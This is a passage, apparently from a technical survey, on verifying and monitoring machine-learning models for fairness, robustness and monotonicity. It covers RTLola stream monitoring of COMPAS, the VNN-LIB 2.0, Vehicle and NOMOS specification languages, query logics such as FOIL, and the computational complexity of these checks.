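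A monitor can compute the acceptance rate so far by counting, without any statistics. It cannot estimate the long-run rate without an assumption about how the biases change. For example, a bank might reject everyone up to some day and accept everyone afterwards, and while it is still rejecting everyone, no monitor can tell whether that day will come.

Even the rate so far can mislead, because an average over a long history changes slowly. Suppose a bank has accepted half of its male and half of its female applicants and then starts to reject every woman. The gap between the two acceptance rates reaches 0.1 after 250 more women apply if 1,000 had applied before, but only after 2,500 more if 10,000 had.

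*Algorithmic Fairness* also considers enforcers, which overrule decisions to keep a rate within a target range. A simple enforcer accepts the next applicant if the acceptance rate for their group is at or below the target, and otherwise rejects them. With a target of one half for both women and men, both rates soon settle near one half. But the rule uses no information about applicants beyond their group, so two identical women who apply one after the other can receive opposite decisions. Equal rates therefore don't guarantee equal treatment, although a practical enforcer should intervene as little as possible.

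### Stream-based monitoring

Some fairness criteria depend on events long after the decision. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, monitor such criteria with RTLola, a specification language for data that arrive over time. An RTLola specification has input streams, which carry events such as applications, and output streams, which compute new values from them. A trigger raises an alarm when a condition on these values becomes true. An output stream can have a separate copy for each person or group, and rules determine when each copy starts and ends.

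Their case study is COMPAS, whose predictions about defendants cover the next two years. The specification is equalized odds. For the half that concerns people who reoffend, the monitor works as follows:

1. When COMPAS assesses a defendant, the monitor opens a record with the person's group and score. A score above 6 counts as high risk.
2. If the person reoffends within 730 days, the monitor notes it in the record.
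3. After 730 days, it adds the result to the counts for the group and deletes the record.
4. It raises an alarm if the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated high risk differs by more than 0.1 between any two groups.

The other half does the same for people who do not reoffend. (One worked example in the paper labels the formula for reoffenders a false positive rate, but it is the true positive rate.)

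With few cases, such shares jump about and would cause false alarms. Baumeister and colleagues therefore estimate each one as

(high-risk reoffenders + γκ) / (reoffenders + κ)

where γ is an initial guess and κ says how many imaginary cases that guess is worth. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 100, a first reoffender with a high score moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.505. Without the imaginary cases, the estimate would be 1.

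In a simulated company that hired 50% of male and 20% of female applicants, the monitor raised alarms continuously from about time step 85. When the company hired half of each group, the monitor raised none. Unlike VeriFair, the monitor gives no error probability for an alarm, so its reliability depends on how well γ, κ and the threshold are chosen. Baumeister and colleagues recommend choosing them by simulation. In one simulation, a university assigned seminar places either at random or by a method that balanced the acceptance rates of women and men. Random assignment caused 187 times as many alarms as the balancing method with κ = 80, but only about 6 times as many with κ = 30.

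The COMPAS experiment replayed the 2013 and 2014 assessments from Broward County, Florida, in chronological order. The monitor could not give a verdict for the first two years, because a defendant counts as a false positive only after two years without a new offence. It then took less than a month to establish that the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by more than 0.1, and the gap stayed well above 0.1 after that.

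Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year wait minor for a tool that courts use for a long time. But on this dataset, the alarm would have come around the beginning of 2015, after COMPAS had made nearly all the predictions in it. A monitor for demographic parity doesn't have to wait, since it uses only the decisions, but a bank that monitors equal opportunity has to wait at least until its loans fall due.

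## Specification languages and the cost of each kind of formula

Each tool can check only formulas written in a language it accepts. These languages differ in the quantifiers they allow, and a formula's quantifiers largely determine how hard it is to check.

### VNN-LIB and its second version

VNN-LIB 1.0 became the common input language of neural network verifiers without a formal definition. A file contained only assertions about variables, whose names began with X for inputs and Y for outputs. Roy and colleagues list four faults:

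- Nobody had defined the syntax formally, so solver developers implemented incompatible variants.
- A file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To check monotonicity, users first had to merge two copies of the network into one. The solver could then no longer share bounds between the copies, and it verified a different file from the one in use.
- The language had no numeric types, so users could not specify whether the solver should reason about exact or rounded numbers.
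- It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a solver or translation tool handled a file correctly.

Cordeiro and colleagues report that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needed a couple of thousand lines in the specification language for a small image, because every pixel needed its own bounds. The language also could not refer to a dataset.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. A VNN-LIB file now declares one or more networks before its assertions. Each declaration gives the numeric type and shape of the network's inputs and outputs, and of any hidden values that the assertions mention. The network itself is still stored in a separate file.

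A specification can link two network declarations. With "equal-to", both refer to the same network file. With "isomorphic-to", they refer to networks with the same structure but possibly different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. In both cases the solver can transfer bounds from one network to the other.

For SMALL NETWORK, which accepts when its score is at least 0.2, this query looks for an applicant who would lose an acceptance by earning more (the line with the version number is omitted):

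```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Z real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (>= Z[0] 0.2))
(assert (< W[0] 0.2))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is the first applicant's income and X[1] is the repayment history. V describes the same applicant with at least as much income. The query is unsatisfiable because the network's decisions are monotone in income.

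The type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding. With the type "float64", the query has a different answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, the applicant (0.75, 0.6) scores 0.20000000000000007 and the applicant (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.19999999999999984, so the program accepts the first and rejects the second, who earns more.

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, a query has a precise meaning. It is satisfiable if, for the given network files, a single assignment of values to all the declared inputs makes every assertion true. This depends on what the networks compute, but ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no formal semantics. Version 2.0 therefore lists what any network format must provide, such as its numeric types and the function each network computes, so a new release of ONNX doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB.

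Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The Agda version ensures that the syntax, typing rules and semantics are consistent with each other. Developers can build on it to prove their tools correct, but it does not itself prove anything about existing solvers.

According to Roy and colleagues, the developers of several unnamed leading solvers have committed to supporting version 2.0. Daggitt planned to send students to help upgrade other solvers. Support can be partial, because a solver may report that it accepts only single-network queries. Such a solver could read a local robustness query in the new format but not the monotonicity query above.

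### What a single query cannot express

A VNN-LIB query existentially quantifies all its inputs, so a single query can decide only specifications whose quantifiers are all existential or all universal.

The requirement that every rejected applicant have a feasible way to gain acceptance combines universal and existential quantifiers. It has the form ∀x ∃x′, and its negation has the form ∃x ∀x′.

A fixed rule for choosing x′ removes the inner quantifier. It settled the question for SMALL NETWORK but may not settle it for every network. Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2024) point out in *Query languages for neural networks* that every first-order formula over the real numbers has an equivalent without quantifiers. But the equivalent can be far longer.

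A single query cannot express a probability, because its assertions concern one joint input at a time. The query "z ≥ 0.2" is satisfiable whether SMALL NETWORK accepts 24% of applicants or one in a billion. Tools such as PV therefore bound the network's output on many boxes of inputs and add up the boxes' probabilities.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle is a language in which users write the quantifiers themselves, and its compiler produces the solver queries. In Vehicle, the monotonicity requirement would look roughly like this, where "score" is the network and "valid" limits both features to the range from 0 to 1:

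```
accepts x = score x ! 0 >= 0.2

monotone = forall x y .
  valid x and valid y and
  x ! 0 <= y ! 0 and x ! 1 == y ! 1 and
  accepts x => accepts y
```

In Vehicle, users can define a condition such as "accepts" once and reuse it. Types include the sizes of inputs and outputs, so the type checker can catch a reference to a nonexistent feature before any solver runs. A specification can also require robustness for each image in a dataset. Vehicle can export a result to Agda, where it can serve as a step in a proof about a larger system, such as a car that the network steers.

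CAISAR has similar aims to Vehicle but builds on WhyML, an existing language for program verification. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR connects to many more solvers than Vehicle and can use several together, but its types cannot record the sizes of inputs. Neither language makes the solvers more powerful. A specification with alternating quantifiers may be easy to write in a language such as Vehicle, but no compiler can translate it directly into one VNN-LIB query.

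### Testing k-safety properties with NOMOS

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) presents NOMOS, a language for properties that relate several runs of a model. A NOMOS specification combines conditions on the inputs, ordinary Python code that runs the model, and conditions on the outputs. One specification for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, takes a defendant, creates a copy with up to ten more felonies, runs the model on both, and requires that the predicted risk be no lower for the copy.

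The Python code allows specifications that no current verifier could handle. One such specification tests a program that lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. It runs the program ten times on the original terrain and ten times on lower terrain, which gives the spacecraft more time to land. It requires at least as many successful landings on the lower terrain as on the original. Christakis and colleagues call this a 20-safety property because it relates 20 runs.

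NOMOS translates each specification into a test program that picks starting inputs (usually from the test data), changes them as specified and checks the outputs. Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets or simulated environments and ran 5,000 tests per property, repeating each run with ten random seeds. They found violations of 26. Four of the other six held trivially because the features involved rarely affected the model's output. The tests took seconds for decision trees and 5 to 20 minutes for most neural networks, but up to 13 hours for a simulated walking robot.

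These are the average numbers of distinct violations for the COMPAS neural network:

| Feature changed | Increase must not lower risk | Decrease must not raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Misdemeanors | 619.7 | 4.0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Other offences | 289.0 | 3.0 |

The two requirements in each row are logically equivalent over the same set of inputs, because swapping the two defendants turns one into the other. Their test results differ because the tests start from real defendants and change them in opposite directions, so they examine different pairs. The 42.9 in the felonies row shows that the requirement fails, despite the 0.0 in the same row.

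The violations were also useful for training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten moon-landing programs normally and ten that also practised on situations where earlier tests had found violations. They compared the programs with the fewest violations from each pair of runs, and found that the extra practice reduced the number of violations in eight of ten cases and never increased it.

### Logics for querying a classifier

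VNN-LIB and NOMOS are languages for stating requirements. Database researchers have instead designed languages for querying a model as one would query a database table.

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes FOIL, a first-order logic for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. Its variables range over partial inputs, in which some features may be undefined (⊥). FOIL has only two predicates. Pos(x) means that x has no undefined features and the classifier accepts it, and x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is defined.

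With the features in the order male, center, employed, owner, the partial input (0, ⊥, ⊥, 0) describes all women without property. LOAN RULE accepts exactly when employed ∧ (male ∨ owner), so it rejects every completion of this input. FOIL can express this, and also that neither 0 could be dropped. Together, these two facts make "not male and not owner" an abductive explanation of Alice's rejection. FOIL can also express that a given set of features determines every decision. If the set consists of all the non-protected features, this is the attribute-change formula, which requires that changing only a protected attribute never changes the class.

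FOIL can't compare the sizes of explanations. LOAN RULE rejects an unemployed woman without property, and her rejection has two abductive explanations, "not employed" and "not male and not owner". Neither contains an unnecessary feature, but "not employed" is shorter. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proves that no FOIL formula can identify shortest explanations, even for decision trees. The paper adds a predicate that compares the number of undefined features in two partial inputs. The extended logic can express shortest explanations and the smallest number of features that must change to alter a decision.

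For numerical features, Grohe and colleagues use first-order logic over the real numbers with a symbol F for the network's function. This is a black-box language, since formulas can mention the network's outputs but not its neurons. An accepted input x is nearest to a when

F(x) ≥ 0.2 ∧ ∀y (F(y) ≥ 0.2 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

where d is the distance. Quantifiers may alternate freely, so the language also covers the requirement that every rejected applicant have a way to gain acceptance.

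First-order logic cannot express averages. Grohe and colleagues consider a score that is zero except at narrow spikes of equal size, some pointing up and others down. Its integral is zero exactly when there are as many upward as downward spikes, and first-order logic cannot compare two counts of unlimited size. The same example rules out a general formula for comparing proportions, which demographic parity requires, because a formula stating that positive scores occupy as much of the input range as negative ones would also compare the numbers of spikes.

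The second language, FO(SUM), has variables that range over neurons instead of real numbers, and it can sum values over neurons. It is a white-box language, so a query can, for example, find which neurons could be removed with little effect on a given output. For networks with a known number of layers, FO(SUM) can express integrals and every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic. If the number of layers is unknown, it can't even express F(0) = 0, because computing an output takes one nested sum per layer.

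*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) describes an extension with recursion. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) notes that the black-box language can express all of the paper's example queries except the Shapley value, which measures a feature's influence by averaging over combinations of the other features.

### From the quantifiers to the cost

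Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computation they require in the worst case grows with their size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. Local robustness is in co-NP because a counterexample serves as the certificate for a "no" answer. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there. No known method solves NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which means time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

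NP and co-NP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each higher level allows one more alternation of quantifiers, so the second level covers statements of the form ∃∀ (the class Σ₂) and ∀∃ (the class Π₂).

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows how to read a property's level from its quantifier prefix:

1. Each equation h = ReLU(t) is a choice between two linear cases. Joining these choices with "and" gives a formula that defines the whole network and whose length is proportional to the network's size.
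2. The formula has extra variables for the hidden values, such as h1 and h2 in SMALL NETWORK. The inputs determine these values, so their quantifiers can join those of the inputs without adding an alternation.
3. The result is a statement about real numbers that uses only addition and multiplication by constants. A theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 places such statements at the level given by their number of alternating quantifier blocks.

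Local robustness, monotonicity and the attribute-change formula each have a single block of "for all" quantifiers, so they are in co-NP. To show that they are also complete, Wurm encodes logical puzzles as networks. Deciding whether a formula such as (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ d) is satisfiable is NP-complete when there can be any number of variables and clauses. From any formula of this form, Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input per variable and a score g between 0 and 1:

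- When every input is 0 or 1, g is 1 if these values satisfy the formula and 0 if they do not.
- If no values satisfy the formula, g is 0 everywhere.
- When every input is 0.5, g is always 0.

Suppose a classifier accepts an input when g is at least 0.5. It rejects the midpoint, and every input of zeros and ones is at L∞ distance 0.5 from the midpoint. The classifier is therefore locally robust around the midpoint at ε = 0.5 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. So a complete verifier that was always fast could quickly decide whether any such formula is satisfiable.

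For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and uses the score ReLU(g − t). If the formula is unsatisfiable, the score is always 0. Otherwise, for some values of the other inputs, the score falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. The score is therefore monotone (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Wurm's third example is called counterfactual fairness. It uses a set A of permitted inputs, described by linear inequalities, and a map ι that changes the protected feature and is its own inverse. For a gender feature g with values 0 and 1, ι replaces g with 1 − g. The network must give x and ι(x) the same class whenever both are in A. Wurm cites Kusner and colleagues for this notion, but it involves no causal model, so it is the attribute-change formula for an attribute with two values.

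Linear inequalities can't restrict g to exactly 0 and 1, so this definition also compares impossible applicants, such as g = 0.3 with g = 0.7. Excluding them does not change the complexity, because Wurm's general argument also covers the condition "g = 0 or g = 1", and the hardness proof uses only these two values.

### One alternation more

The question of whether an error-tolerant counterfactual explanation exists within a given distance has the prefix ∃x′ ∀x, so it is in Σ₂ by Wurm's argument. This is only an upper bound, and the problem might be easier.

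Wurm does prove completeness for a similar problem, detecting backdoors. A network has a backdoor if there is a small patch that makes it output a chosen class when pasted over part of any image. Deciding whether such a patch exists is Σ₂-complete if its pixels can take only finitely many values. In that case, no method can replace the search for a patch with a polynomial number of robustness queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few researchers expect.

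The proof does not work for patches with arbitrary real values. In Wurm's networks, an input of 0.5 makes a variable and its negation both count as false, so a patch does not have to make either one true. The x′ in a robust explanation also ranges over real numbers, so a hardness proof would have to deal with the same problem.

FOIL does not limit quantifier alternation. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues show that evaluating its queries on decision trees is hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy. They therefore designed restricted languages whose queries need only a constant or polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver.

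### Problems outside the hierarchy

**Uncertain weights.** A bank may want an explanation that stays valid after retraining, as long as the new weights lie in given intervals. Weights multiply the values that pass through the network, so if both are unknown, the formula contains products of variables and is no longer linear. Wurm proves that checking an output condition for all such weights is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of "for all" statements about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. This holds even for a single fixed input and very narrow intervals, although the proof needs a network that uses the same weights in two places. Interval bounds on the weights can still prove many cases, but no polynomial-time method can decide every case unless P = NP.

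**Sigmoid networks.** Some networks use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. Wurm's co-NP membership result does not apply to them because no finite set of linear pieces describes this curve. Checking monotonicity or the attribute-change formula is then at least as hard as every problem in ∀ℝ. According to Wurm, this is why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness.

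**Group fairness.** Computing an acceptance rate requires counting the accepted inputs, not just finding one. The complexity class for such counting problems is #P, which includes counting the solutions of a logical formula. Wurm expects the counting versions of the co-NP-complete problems to be #P-complete but leaves this open.

Computing a classifier's exact acceptance rate is at least as hard as counting solutions, as the network with score g shows. If each of its n inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its acceptance rate is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. Estimating the rate is much easier, because the number of samples VeriFair needs does not depend on how complicated the network is.

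For **Binary input Classifier Logic (BCL)**, Liu and Lorini instead study whether at least one classifier satisfies a given formula. Deciding this takes polynomial time if the set of features is finite and fixed. With LOAN RULE's four features and two classes, a model accepts, rejects or excludes each of the sixteen inputs. There are therefore at most 3^16, or about 43 million, models, and this number does not grow with the length of the formula.

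With infinitely many features available, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes at least exponential time. It becomes NP-complete if the only modal operator allowed in formulas is [∅], which means "at every input". One can rewrite every other operator [X] using [∅], but the rewritten formula lists all combinations of values of the features in X, so it can be exponentially longer.

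### Why hard problems can be quick to solve

These results concern the worst case, and actual solver times often differ quite a lot from it. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances in the main track, many of them on local robustness. In the tests of SABRE, only 39% of the problems that compare two inputs were solved. Both kinds of problem are in co-NP, so the complexity class does not explain the gap, which has more to do with how large a region the solver must cover and how tight its bounds are.

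Wurm's proof uses networks built to encode logical puzzles. In a trained network, most inputs may lie far enough from a decision boundary for simple bounds to settle the question. But Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average even when random noise is added to all the weights. So the easier cases must be partly due to training or the choice of specifications, not randomness alone.

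The cost also depends on the number of inputs. Grohe and colleagues note that when this number is fixed, a fixed black-box query takes, in principle, only polynomial time in the size of the ReLU network. This does not contradict Wurm, whose networks gain an input with every variable of the puzzle. For example, in a network with two inputs and a single layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line. Since 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, at most that many of the 2^300 on/off combinations can occur.

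A favourable complexity class does not guarantee speed either. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues left part of their method for decision trees out of their program because one polynomial-time step has an impractically large constant factor. The part they implemented solves NP-hard problems, yet it takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

The table compares the main requirements. The complexities are for ReLU networks, except in the dataset row, which applies to any classifier whose decisions are known. "Black-box logic" is the language of Grohe and colleagues with the symbol F.

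| Requirement | Formula shape | Language | Kind of tool | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ∀x | VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0, Vehicle, black-box logic | Robustness verifier | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | ∀x, x′ | VNN-LIB 2.0, NOMOS, black-box logic | Verifier for two copies, or tester | co-NP-complete |
| Protected attribute never changes the class | ∀x, x′ | VNN-LIB 2.0, NOMOS; FOIL and BCL for yes/no features | Fairness verifier, or tester | co-NP-complete for two values |
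| Counterfactual explanation within distance δ | ∃x | VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0, black-box logic | SMT or mixed-integer solver | NP-complete |
| Explanation that tolerates errors | ∃x′ ∀x | Black-box logic | Loop of proposals and checks | In Σ₂, completeness unknown |
| Every rejected applicant can gain acceptance | ∀x ∃x′ | Black-box logic | Verifier, once a fixed rule replaces ∃x′ | In Π₂, completeness unknown |
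| Group fairness on a dataset | Comparison of rates | StatEL | Program that counts rows | Time proportional to the number of rows |
| Group fairness under a population model | Comparison of probabilities | Programs for the population and the classifier, as in FairSquare | Branch and bound, or sampling | Exact rates at least as hard as #P |
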